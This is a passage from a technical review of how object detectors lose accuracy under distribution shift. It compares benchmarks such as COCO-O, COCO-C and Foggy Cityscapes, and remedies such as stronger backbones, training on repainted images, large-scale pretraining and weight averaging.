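| Weather | 961 | 4,509 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| Painting | 954 | 4,879 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Handmake | 961 | 3,266 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Cartoon | 1,996 | 8,774 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| Tattoo | 918 | 1,489 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Sketch | 992 | 3,707 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Mean of the six | | | 16.4 | 17.1 |

Faster R-CNN falls from 37.4 AP on COCO to an average of 16.4 on COCO-O, a relative drop of 56% (the paper's abstract gives 55.7%). On COCO-C, a separately trained copy of the same detector drops by 49.8%. The COCO-O average weights every domain equally, but the losses range from one third in bad weather to three quarters on sketches.

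Mao and colleagues also measured how far each test set lies from ordinary COCO images, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a neural network's features on two sets of images. The distance is about three times as large for COCO-O (132) as for COCO-C (41), but the relative drop is only six percentage points larger. This measure is therefore as poor a guide to the loss as the pixel measures were for corruptions.

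Some of the drop may have causes other than appearance. COCO-O has about four boxes per image (fewer than two among the tattoos), while COCO has seven. COCO-O also has slightly more images with a single object, although the scores hardly changed when Mao and colleagues removed some of these. Labelling rules may also contribute. The images on which most detectors fail include characters from *The Powerpuff Girls* and *Dora the Explorer*, whose correct label is "person". A detector cannot learn from photographs of real people whether that label covers cartoon figures, so a miss here is partly due to concept shift.

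### Effective robustness

Like mPC, a COCO-O score tends to rise with accuracy on ordinary images. Effective robustness (ER) subtracts the part that this accuracy predicts. Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of eleven older detectors, found a slope of 0.45, and defined

$$\text{ER} = \text{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - 0.45 \times \text{mAP}_{\text{COCO}} .$$

For Faster R-CNN this gives $16.4 - 0.45 \times 37.4 \approx -0.4$, and for DETR $17.1 - 0.45 \times 42.0 = -1.8$. DETR is more accurate on the shifted images but less robust by this measure, because it scores 17.1, below the 18.9 expected from its COCO score.

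Since the formula has no constant term, it can also be written with the share of accuracy that a detector keeps, $r = \text{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}} / \text{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}$:

$$\text{ER} = \text{mAP}_{\text{COCO}} \times (r - 0.45) .$$

ER is therefore positive exactly when a detector keeps more than 45% of its COCO score. Faster R-CNN keeps 44% and DETR 41%. ER still depends somewhat on clean accuracy, as the second form shows. If two detectors both keep half their score, the one with 40 AP on COCO gets an ER of 2 and the one with 60 AP gets 3.

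DETR's low ER comes from the artistic domains. In bad weather, DETR keeps 71% of its COCO score and Faster R-CNN keeps 67%, but on cartoons DETR keeps only 29% and Faster R-CNN 37%. A developer who rejected DETR for an outdoor system because of its ER would be basing that decision on its results with drawings.

Using the fitted line as a baseline assumes that its eleven detectors represent normal behaviour. A different set of eleven would shift the zero point, which matters when ER is small. With a slope of 0.44, for example, Faster R-CNN's ER would be about −0.1 and DETR's −1.4. A detector half a point below the line is hardly distinguishable from one on it.

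A second assumption is that the line continues beyond the accuracies used to fit it. EVA, a very large model and the best detector in the comparison, scores 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O, where the line predicts 28.9. A small error in the slope could not explain this 29-point gap. But ER also assumes that the six domains are equally new to every detector, and EVA was trained on much more than COCO's photographs. Mao and colleagues warn that such models may do well because their training data included images of these kinds.

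ER helps to judge whether a new design is more robust or only more accurate, but it is a bad basis for choosing a detector. SSD, an early one-stage detector, has an ER of +0.4, higher than DETR's, but its COCO-O score is only 13.6.

### Rain, snow, night and fog on the road

Weather and darkness matter most in driving, where testers can sort existing recordings instead of searching the web for images. BDD100K contains 100,000 driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on its clear-weather images and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy conditions. They kept the three test sets the same size because AP tends to fall as a test set grows. In a second experiment, they trained on daytime images and compared the detector's results on day and night images.

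| Test | AP in ordinary conditions | AP after the shift | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, clear to rainy | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99% |
| BDD100K, clear to snowy | 27.8 | 23.6 | 85% |
| BDD100K, day to night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 72% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, light fog | 36.4 | 30.2 | 83% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, medium fog | 36.4 | 25.1 | 69% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, dense fog | 36.4 | 18.7 | 51% |

The result for rain is less reassuring than it looks because, as Michaelis and colleagues point out, many images labelled "rainy" show only wet roads. The test therefore doesn't show how detectors would perform in a downpour. The BDD100K annotations record rain but not how badly it obscured the view, and a natural-shift test has no severity scale unless someone grades the images.

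Accuracy falls by more than a quarter at night. Darkness is probably the main cause, but traffic also differs at night, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

BDD100K's validation set contains only 13 foggy images, too few for a meaningful score, so Michaelis and colleagues used Foggy Cityscapes, a version of Cityscapes with simulated fog. The fog has three densities, with attenuation coefficients $\beta$ of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. The fraction of light that reaches the camera from an object at distance $d$ is $e^{-\beta d}$, which is 78%, 61% or 37% for a car 50 metres away. In the densest fog, Faster R-CNN loses almost half its accuracy. The streets and boxes are the same in every version, so fog alone causes the loss. Foggy Cityscapes is therefore a carefully made corruption test, although it is often used as a stand-in for natural fog, and its value depends on how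 faithful the simulation is.

### Testing on another dataset

A broader test is to train a detector on one public dataset and run it on another. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, did this for every pairing of four datasets. COCO and Objects365 (a collection with 365 classes) show everyday scenes of all kinds, while Cityscapes and BDD100K show only driving. The detector was always Faster R-CNN with the same backbone and training schedule. Scores are AP, and each row shows how the four trained detectors do on one test set:

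| Tested on | Trained on COCO | Trained on Objects365 | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.6 | 28.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Objects365 | 4.6 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| Cityscapes | 20.6 | 26.8 | 40.2 | 27.5 |
| BDD100K | 13.1 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 29.8 |

The paper is inconsistent about which sets in the grid are for training and which are for testing. The table above follows the paper's column headings, but the paper's prose swaps the two, and its abstract and conclusion name opposite directions as the worst. The headings are more likely to be right, because under them the detector trained on a dataset's own images always scores highest on that dataset, which isn't true if the sets are swapped.

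Under either reading, transfer between BDD100K and Cityscapes, two driving datasets with largely the same classes, is much better in one direction (27.5 AP) than in the other (2.5 AP). If the headings are right, a detector trained on BDD100K works fairly well on Cityscapes, but one trained on Cityscapes hardly works on BDD100K. That would make sense, because BDD100K includes night, rain and snow and Cityscapes doesn't. Cityscapes is also much smaller, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of quantity.

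The measured loss also depends on the baseline. The detector trained on BDD100K scores 29.8 on BDD100K and 27.5 on Cityscapes, a loss of 2.3 points. A detector trained on Cityscapes scores 40.2 on the same Cityscapes images, and against that baseline the loss is 12.7 points. The second loss is larger because Cityscapes is easier than BDD100K for a detector trained on the dataset it is tested on. Few natural-shift tests include this second comparison. COCO-O, for instance, has no detector trained on tattoos to show how much of the low tattoo score is due to the difficulty of tattoos.

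Differences in class lists complicate all these scores. Chakraborty and colleagues counted only classes that have the same name in both datasets, so different cells of the grid average over different classes. To measure how much mismatched names lowered accuracy, they repeated the scoring with a looser rule. They used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to compare each predicted class name with the names in the test set, and replaced it with the closest one if the two were similar enough. This raised the transfer scores by 1.2 to 3.6 points, so they conclude that appearance matters far more than naming in the worst cases. However, another table in the paper lists a gain of 25 points from Objects365 to BDD100K, where the grid shows a gain of 2 or 3. The size of the naming effect is therefore unclear, and renaming classes cannot correct for differences in how annotators drew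 the boxes.

### Testing at another site

Using one team of annotators for both places removes some of these complications. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, did so for the detection of landmines lying on the ground. Their dataset has 33,771 frames, mostly from a ground robot's videos of harmless stand-ins for two types of mine. They trained 35 detectors on recordings from Italy, then tested them on other Italian recordings and on recordings from the United States. The table gives AP50 for five of them, with their ranks among the 35:

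| Detector | Italy | United States | Rank in Italy | Rank in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 90.8 | 47.0 | 1 | 15 |
| RF-DETR-L | 88.0 | 79.9 | 18 | 1 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 23 | 2 |
| RT-DETR-L | 80.9 | 22.2 | 29 | 34 |
| D-FINE-L | 77.7 | 56.9 | 33 | 5 |

All 35 detectors lost accuracy at the new sites, but by such different amounts that their ranking at the familiar sites was almost useless for choosing among them. YOLOv12-S ranked first in Italy but lost nearly half its score abroad. RF-DETR-L, a transformer detector, ranked in the middle in Italy and was clearly the best in the United States. A detector's family does not predict the outcome either, since two other transformer detectors, RT-DETR-L and D-FINE-L, ranked near opposite ends in the United States.

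Lekhak and colleagues also report recall at a fixed confidence threshold. They chose the threshold on Italian validation images, as a user would have to before travelling to a new site. YOLOv12-S found 85% of the mines in the Italian test and 40% in the American one. RF-DETR-L fell from 81% to 68%, so even the best detector missed about a third of the visible mines in the American test.

An error in the original labels had made the loss look much worse. The American labels had the two mine types swapped, so a detector that named a mine correctly received no credit. Five versions of YOLOv8 trained on the original labels averaged 69.4 in Italy and 10.1 in the United States. Correcting the swap, without changing the detectors or their output, raised the American score to 35.0. Lekhak and colleagues then relabelled every frame, because the old labels also missed many mines and marked some where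 there were none. With the new labels used for both training and testing, the averages are 87.5 in Italy and 42.9 in the United States. The loss is still about 45 points, but researchers should check for swapped or missing labels before drawing conclusions from a surprisingly large drop.

The corrected comparison still does not isolate the effect of place, because terrain, vegetation, camera angle and distance to the mines all change together. Also, 81% of the American frames contain a mine, compared with only 27% of the Italian test frames. Empty frames give a detector many chances for false positives, so the American set is easier in this respect and the measured loss may be too small. The number of frames also overstates the amount of evidence, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. The Italian test set comes from six folders of video frames and the American set from ten.

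Such results are informative only if the training data contains no images from the test site. Lekhak and colleagues cite a drone study by Baur and colleagues in which accuracy was 99.3% on a partly withheld test set and 71.5% on a completely withheld one. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) warns that training and test areas may overlap in xBD, a dataset of satellite images of buildings before and after disasters, and that this would inflate published scores.

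*The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) tested models on a stricter split, in which the test set contained only disasters absent from training. The models map damage pixel by pixel rather than output boxes, but the test design would work equally well for detectors. ChangeMamba, the best model on the original split, generalised poorly to the new disasters, while a simpler two-step method generalised better. The paper suggests that ChangeMamba had memorised features of particular places and events. The corresponding precaution for a detector is to split the data by site or event, never by individual image.

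### What each design can show

Between corruption and collected images lies a third option, the simulation of whole scenes. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides aerial images under six simulated weather conditions, with a baseline detector for each and test sets that mix them. The type of scene stays constant, so the weather can vary without a change of place. The designs differ mainly in what they keep fixed:

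| Design | Example | What stays the same | What a drop shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted copies | COCO-C, Foggy Cityscapes | scene, objects and boxes | the effect of one degradation, as far as the software imitates it well |
| Simulated scenes | MDS-A | type of scene | the effect of simulated conditions on simulated images |
| Sorted recordings | BDD100K | data source and class list | the total loss in such recordings, including changes in traffic |
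| Collected images | COCO-O | class list | the loss across very different styles, including changes in composition |
| New site | SULAND_v2 | classes and labelling rules | the loss after one particular move |
| New dataset | COCO to BDD100K | shared class names | the loss from images and labelling habits combined |

The most controlled tests reveal the least about the full loss in use, because real conditions change several things at once. But a tester who finds a large loss at a new site can look for the cause by testing the detector on corrupted copies of the familiar images. If added darkness or blur produces a similar loss, lighting or focus is a likely explanation. Otherwise, the background, viewpoint or labels are worth checking.

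### Whether corruption tests predict natural shifts

Corruption tests take little effort, so it would be convenient if they could replace tests on collected images. Michaelis and colleagues argued in 2019 that better results on their corruption benchmark correspond to greater robustness against real rain, snow and night. Their evidence is that scores rose on both corrupted and naturally shifted images when they added copies of the training images repainted in the style of artworks.

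The gains differ greatly in size, however. On Cityscapes-C, mPC rose from 12.2 to 17.2, and in the densest simulated fog AP rose from 18.7 to 26.2. On real images, the gains were 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night. Training only on repainted images raised mPC on Cityscapes-C to 14.7 but lowered AP on BDD100K's night images from 21.5 to 16.8. These two results come from detectors trained on different datasets, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The 2019 results support the view that, with one training method, scores on synthetic and real images improve together, but nobody could have predicted the size of the real gains from the synthetic ones.

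Mao and colleagues object that software corruptions cannot easily change an object's pose or shape, that they leave artefacts of their own, and that they do not cover changes such as drawings. They add that scores on COCO-C rise with clean accuracy more closely than scores on COCO-O do, so that COCO-O measures something beyond the usual test. This is a good argument for having both tests. It does not establish that COCO-C fails to predict COCO-O, which requires a comparison of the same detectors on both. Seven designs appear in the results of both papers, and allow a rough one:

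| Detector and backbone | AP on COCO (2019) | mPC on COCO-C | AP on COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 18.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101-32x4d | 40.1 | 22.3 | 20.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101-64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 20.2 |

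The detectors rank in the same order on both tests, except that the bottom two swap places over a difference of 0.2 points. Clean accuracy is a worse predictor, because Cascade R-CNN ranks second on clean images but fourth on both shifted tests. So COCO-C contained information about natural shift that the ordinary COCO score lacked. But the evidence is thin, because the seven designs are closely related and the two papers used separately trained copies whose COCO scores differ by up to two points.

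A larger study exists for image classifiers. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked which selections of corruptions best predict natural shifts. They began with 40 corruptions and calculated how far each pair overlaps, meaning how far training on one protects against the other. If $R_c^{m}$ is the share of its clean accuracy that model $m$ keeps under corruption $c$, with $m_1$ trained on corruption 1, $m_2$ on corruption 2 and $m_0$ on clean images only, the overlap is

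$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{m_0}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{m_0}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{m_0}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{m_0}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction divides the protection gained from training on the other corruption by the protection gained from training on the tested corruption. If training on noise recovers 15 points under blur and training on blur recovers 30, the first fraction is 0.5. Laugros and colleagues used these overlaps to sort the corruptions into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions.

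They then drew thousands of random selections of corruptions from the groups and tested 21 classifiers on each selection and on five sets of naturally shifted images. For each pairing of a selection with a shifted set, they calculated the correlation between the classifiers' accuracy losses on the two. The correlation was higher for selections that covered more groups, even with the number of corruptions held constant. Six corruptions from two groups gave an average correlation of 0.67, and six from six groups gave 0.72. The correlation also rose when selections had equal numbers of corruptions from each group, and when they had more corruptions per group. The best selections, with three corruptions from each of the six groups, averaged 0.75.

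Two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-P and ImageNet-C (the classification test from which COCO-C takes its fifteen corruptions), had average correlations between 0.65 and 0.70. A balanced set of six corruptions thus predicted natural shifts slightly better than the standard fifteen, which include three kinds of noise and four of blur. The correlations also varied widely with the kind of natural shift. The two benchmarks had correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 for ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs gathered in the same way as the original ImageNet, but only 0.44 and 0.57 for ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions.

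That pattern fits part of the objection from Mao and colleagues, since corruption tests are least informative about drawings and paintings. It also supports limited use of corruption tests for ordinary photographs, as does the agreement Dong and colleagues found between simulated and real bad weather for 3D detectors. But even a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only a little over half the variation between classifiers, which do not have to locate objects as detectors do. A detector's corruption score can help narrow down a list of candidates, but the final choice requires labelled images from where the detector will be used.

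## Finding which part fails, and reducing the loss by training

A shift test measures how much performance a detector loses but doesn't identify the cause. To find the part responsible, researchers replace the backbone, neck or head, one at a time, with a stronger design and retrain the detector in the same way. They then compare how much each replacement improves performance on ordinary images and on shifted ones.

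### Swapping backbones, necks and heads

Michaelis and colleagues made such swaps in 2019. They started from Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, which scores 36.3 AP on COCO and 18.2 mPC on COCO-C.

| New design | Part changed | Gain in clean AP | Gain in mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | backbone | 2.2 | 2.7 | 54.2% |
| ResNeXt-101-32x4d | backbone | 3.8 | 4.1 | 55.5% |
| ResNeXt-101-64x4d | backbone | 5.0 | 5.2 | 56.6% |
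| Mask R-CNN | head | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | head | 4.1 | 1.9 | 49.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | head | 4.9 | 2.5 | 50.2% |

Only about half of the AP that better heads added on clean images carried over to corrupted ones, so rPC (the share of clean AP that a detector keeps under corruption) stayed near 50%. The gains from stronger backbones carried over in full. rPC is an imperfect measure because it tends to rise with clean AP, but the two columns of gains avoid this problem and support the same conclusion.

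The likely reason is that the head receives only the features that the backbone computes from the pixels, not the pixels themselves. If noise has already removed a pedestrian's outline from those features, a more sophisticated head can't recover it. The best detector in the 2019 comparison, Hybrid Task Cascade, reached an rPC of 64.7%, but it combined a stronger backbone, a better head and extra training data, so its result can't be credited to any one of them.

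Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the naturally shifted images of COCO-O and also swapped the neck. The last column gives effective robustness (ER), which is a detector's actual COCO-O score minus the COCO-O score predicted from its COCO score.

| Faster R-CNN with | Part changed | COCO | COCO-O | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard neck and head | none | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
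| ResNet-101 | backbone | 39.4 | 19.1 | +1.4 |
| Swin-T | backbone | 42.5 | 21.1 | +1.9 |
| PVTv2-B2 | backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 |
| PAFPN | neck | 37.5 | 16.8 | −0.1 |
| NAS-FPN | neck | 38.0 | 15.1 | −2.0 |
| Cascade | head | 40.3 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Double head | head | 40.0 | 18.6 | +0.6 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with PVTv2-B2, a transformer backbone, adds 8.5 points on COCO-O. The same swap adds 8.6 points to RetinaNet. The best neck adds 0.4 points and the best head adds 2.2. PVTv2-B2 also adds 8.2 points on ordinary COCO images. That improvement alone would predict a gain of 3.7 points on COCO-O, so a little over half of the 8.5-point gain is robustness that clean accuracy doesn't explain. NAS-FPN gains 0.6 points on COCO but loses 1.3 on COCO-O, a loss that testing only on COCO would miss.

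A backbone also comes with its earlier training, so swapping backbones mixes the effects of architecture and training. Mao and colleagues kept ResNet-50 and varied only its training before the detector's own. With the usual training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Faster R-CNN scores 16.4 on COCO-O. It scores 19.0 with an improved training recipe on the same photographs, almost the same as with the larger ResNet-101, and 18.7 with a larger version of ImageNet. Here too, a higher score on COCO doesn't guarantee a higher score on COCO-O. SwAV, a method that learns from ImageNet without its labels, raised the COCO score by 1.2 points but lowered the COCO-O score by 0.9.

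Transformer backbones help, but detectors in the DETR family, which use transformers to produce the boxes, fall below the trend on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that DETR's learned object queries or its one-to-one pairing of predictions with objects depend more on the training data than the hand-designed rules of older detectors do.

### Missed objects and missing candidates

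Swapping parts locates the weakness but does not show how the detector fails. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) studied this in *ContextShift* by changing an object's surroundings while keeping the object itself. They altered COCO's validation images in two ways. In the first, they rotated, shrank, enlarged or moved a single object within its scene and used a second network to fill the hole it left. In the second, they kept the objects and replaced the background with a plain colour, a gradient, smooth noise or a photograph of a place.

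For the photographs, they measured how well an object class $o$ fits a type of place $p$ by normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)},$$

where $P(o,p)$ is the fraction of images that show place $p$ and contain the object. The value is 0 if object and place occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a zen garden.

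Five detectors were tested at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25: Faster R-CNN, a recent YOLO, and three transformer detectors. On images with one object and a new photographic background, missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false positives fell by a third or more. Faster R-CNN had the largest increase in misses, yet it kept about 89% of its AP50. Both results are possible if it missed few objects to begin with. For example, a detector that goes from missing 5 objects in 100 to missing 16 has more than tripled its misses but still finds 84.

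The five detectors lose nearly the same share of their COCO score on COCO-O, between 49.6% and 50.8%. On ContextShift's images, however, the number of missed objects per image rises by 23.5% for one detector and 71.8% for another. The COCO-O losses would therefore not help a developer choose between them for a task in which misses are dangerous.

A detector can miss an object in two ways. It may place a box on the object but give it a confidence below the threshold, or it may produce no usable box there at all. Zlotnikov and colleagues separated these cases by counting the objects that had at least one candidate box with an IoU of 0.5 or more, whatever its confidence. They sorted the new backgrounds into five bins by how well they fit the object:

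| Fit between object and background | Change in objects with a candidate box | Change in confidence of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Best | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Candidates disappear far more often than their confidence falls, so lowering the threshold recovered only some of the missed objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues are suitably cautious in calling the result consistent with fewer candidates arising. The confidence column includes only objects that have a candidate both before and after the change, so it leaves out the worst-affected objects and understates the fall in confidence. The detectors also kept their standard post-processing, which may discard a weak box before it is counted.

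Surprisingly, detection works best for objects that fit their scene moderately well, not for those that fit it best. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of properties for familiar scenes, such as the usual lighting or size of an object, and that pasted objects fall outside that range. Unaltered COCO photographs show the same pattern more weakly. AP50 is 23% to 35% lower for the objects that fit their scene worst than for the middle fifth, and 6% to 14% lower for those that fit best. Pasting alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, although objects in unusual places may also be smaller or more hidden.

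The geometric changes are weaker evidence about context. Detectors keep only 57% of their AP50 under rotation, but rotation also changes how the object itself looks, as with an upside-down car. They keep 94% when an object is moved, which doesn't change its appearance.

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested a remedy by retraining YOLO with about 11,000 manipulated images added to COCO's training set. On ordinary images, misses fell by 9% to 21%, depending on the type of manipulation. But the number of detections also rose by 22% to 36%, and returning more boxes reduces misses by itself, so the AP50 gain of 1.1% to 2.6% is the better measure of the improvement.

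### Training on repainted images

An easier remedy is to change the training images and keep the architecture. Michaelis and colleagues used a style-transfer network to repaint a copy of every training photograph with the texture of a randomly chosen painting, then trained Faster R-CNN on the originals and the copies together. A repainted car keeps its outline and its labelled box, but its surface may consist of brush strokes. The detector can therefore no longer rely on fine texture, which noise and blur damage first, and has to make more use of shape.

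| Shifted test set | Clean score, standard training | Clean score, with copies | Shifted score, standard training | Shifted score, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C (AP50) | 80.5 | 80.4 | 48.6 | 56.2 |
| COCO-C | 36.3 | 34.6 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 36.3 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, thickest fog | 36.4 | 36.3 | 18.7 | 26.2 |

On COCO, the method gains 2.2 points on corrupted images and loses 1.7 on clean ones, so it raises the average score only if more than about 44% of the images in use are as badly degraded as those in the benchmark. On the street scenes in Cityscapes, it loses almost nothing on clean images, and the threshold is 2%.

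The detector itself needs to train on the repainted images. Michaelis and colleagues found that pretraining the backbone on repainted ImageNet photographs and then training the detector on ordinary COCO images raised mPC by only 0.5 points, from 15.5 to 16.0.

Mao and colleagues found that training Faster R-CNN on copies of images repainted in the style of paintings raised its score on COCO-O from 16.4 to 20.4, and they reported a loss of 0.7 points on COCO. Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-T gives a gain of about the same size. But one of COCO-O's six domains consists of paintings, so training on the repainted copies partly prepares the detector for that domain.

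Adding the expected corruption to the training images can work for a known fault, but it may not help with other faults, as Robert Geirhos and others found for image classifiers in 2018. A plausible reason is that different corruptions call for different adjustments. A network can learn to cope with noise by smoothing over small fluctuations between pixels, but blur has already removed those fluctuations along with the fine edges, so more smoothing is useless or harmful. Training on one corruption can still protect against a closely related one, as the overlaps measured by Laugros and colleagues imply. Random paintings vary texture in so many ways that a network cannot adjust to one particular disturbance, which may be why repainting helps more broadly.

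Some ordinary training techniques also help detectors cope with dataset shift. Mao and colleagues retrained the one-stage detector YOLOX-S several times, each time leaving out one type of image augmentation. Removing MixUp, which blends two images into one, lowered the detector's COCO-O score from 19.8 to 17.7, while removing random colour changes lowered it by only 0.3. Training for longer did not consistently improve effective robustness.

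Training on adversarial examples, images with tiny changes computed to mislead the network, had mixed results. Det-AdvProp, which uses them to improve general accuracy, raised EfficientDet-D1 from 22.0 to 22.9 on COCO-O and by 0.6 points on COCO. RobustDet, which uses them to defend against attacks, lowered an SSD detector from 18.7 to 13.7 on COCO-O, so resistance to attacks evidently does not ensure resistance to natural shift.

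### Pre-training on far more images

The largest gains come from pre-training on image collections many times the size of COCO. Some of these collections pair images with text. GLIP, for example, learns to match regions of an image with words, so it can then look for any class named in a text prompt. Such detectors are called open-vocabulary. EVA is a general vision model with about a billion parameters.

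| Detector | Additional training data | COCO | COCO-O | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, Swin-B | no | 51.9 | 25.5 | 49% |
| ViTDet-H | no | 58.7 | 34.3 | 58% |
| GLIP-T | yes | 46.6 | 29.0 | 62% |
| GLIP-L | yes | 51.4 | 48.0 | 93% |
| EVA | yes | 64.2 | 57.8 | 90% |

GLIP-L and Cascade Mask R-CNN are almost equally accurate on COCO, but GLIP-L scores nearly twice as high on COCO-O. Learning from text is not enough by itself, because the smaller GLIP-T keeps only 62% of its COCO score on COCO-O. Larger models are also slower. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, GLIP-L processed one image every two seconds, while YOLOv7, which scores 29.0 on COCO-O, processed 161 per second.

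Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, tested three other detectors of this kind without training them on COCO. OWL-ViT fell from 26.4 AP on COCO to 16.0 on COCO-O, YOLO-World from 39.3 to 23.4, and Grounding DINO from 48.4 to 41.5. YOLO-World lost little in bad weather (37.9) but reached only 15.0 on sketches, so a detector that can search for any named class does not necessarily recognise that class in every style.

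Grounding DINO's apparently small loss is not reliable. Chhipa and colleagues took its COCO score from the original Grounding DINO paper and measured the other scores themselves, using a prompt that listed only the classes present in each image. Such a prompt makes the task easier, because the detector cannot mistake a dog for a sheep when sheep are not listed. Other results suggest that their set-up also somehow lowered the detector's scores. At the mildest level of brightness corruption, Grounding DINO scores 26.1, little more than half its COCO score from the original paper, although such a change hardly affects other detectors.

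Comparing severities within the same set-up avoids relying on the borrowed number. As Gaussian noise increases from level 1 to level 5, Grounding DINO falls from 21.8 to 12.7 AP, OWL-ViT from 22.4 to 4.6 and YOLO-World from 28.2 to 2.1. Grounding DINO holds up best under heavy corruption, but it still loses more than 40% of its AP between the mildest and the strongest noise.

Newer backbones reduce the loss further and need no text for training. *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a detector built on DINOv3, a 7-billion-parameter backbone trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. The backbone's weights stay fixed, and only the parts that turn its features into boxes are trained on labelled objects. The detector scores 66.3 on COCO-O and has an mPC of 54.9 on COCO-C. Its effective robustness of 36.7 implies a COCO score of about 65.6. It therefore loses no accuracy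 on average on COCO-O, where Faster R-CNN loses 56%, but loses about 16% under the corruptions in COCO-C.

How much of this is robustness depends on whether these models saw similar images in training, because COCO-O's images come from the web, as such training sets usually do. Earlier exposure to cartoons doesn't matter to someone who needs a detector that works on cartoons, but it can make the COCO-O score a poor predictor of performance under shifts that are rare on the web, such as a damaged sensor or an unusual camera angle.

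### Combining weights and adapting after training

Users often start from a strong general detector and fine-tune it, meaning that they continue its training on images of their own. This raises accuracy on those images but can undo some of the robustness the detector had. *WiSE-OD* (2025) repairs this by averaging the two detectors' weights,

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{COCO}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{infrared}},$$

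with $\lambda = 0.5$. Here $\theta_{\text{COCO}}$ holds the weights of a detector trained on COCO's colour photographs, and $\theta_{\text{infrared}}$ holds the weights of the same detector after fine-tuning on infrared images. Each weight in one has a counterpart in the other because the second detector started as a copy of the first. The result is a single network that runs as fast as either.

The experiments with Faster R-CNN on LLVIP, a set of infrared surveillance images with labelled pedestrians, also include a detector whose backbone stayed as COCO training had left it while only the head learned from infrared images. The scores are AP50, with corruptions at the highest severity:

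| Test images | COCO detector | Fine-tuned | Only head trained | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 71.2 | 93.7 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.2 | 67.5 | 75.1 | 86.7 |
| Snow | 33.7 | 13.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Fog | 59.6 | 50.9 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 10.6 |

Averaging raises mPC over 14 corruptions from 56.4 for the fine-tuned detector to 75.1, and it also improves the score on uncorrupted images. Training only the head gives an mPC of 71.0, so changing the backbone caused most of the robustness loss in fine-tuning. This matches the results from swapping parts.

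In the table's contrast row, the fine-tuned detector finds nothing, and averaging restores little of the original COCO detector's ability to detect objects in low-contrast images. Where low contrast is expected, freezing the backbone and training only the head would work better. The table also covers only one class at a lenient IoU threshold, so the gains may not carry over to harder tasks.

Chen and colleagues leave all weights unchanged and spend more computation on each image. Their method, GramLoop, runs three of DINOv3's 40 layers two more times, in the hope of refining the features. Because repeated passes can also damage them, GramLoop checks each proposed change against the ordinary pass. It divides the image into patches, computes how similar every patch's features are to those of every other patch, and measures how far the new pass alters these similarities. If $d_p$ is this alteration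 for patch $p$, GramLoop accepts the fraction

$$g_p = \exp\left(-\frac{d_p}{\text{median}(d)}\right)$$

of the proposed change. A typical patch thus takes on 37% of it, and a patch with four times the typical alteration takes on 2%.

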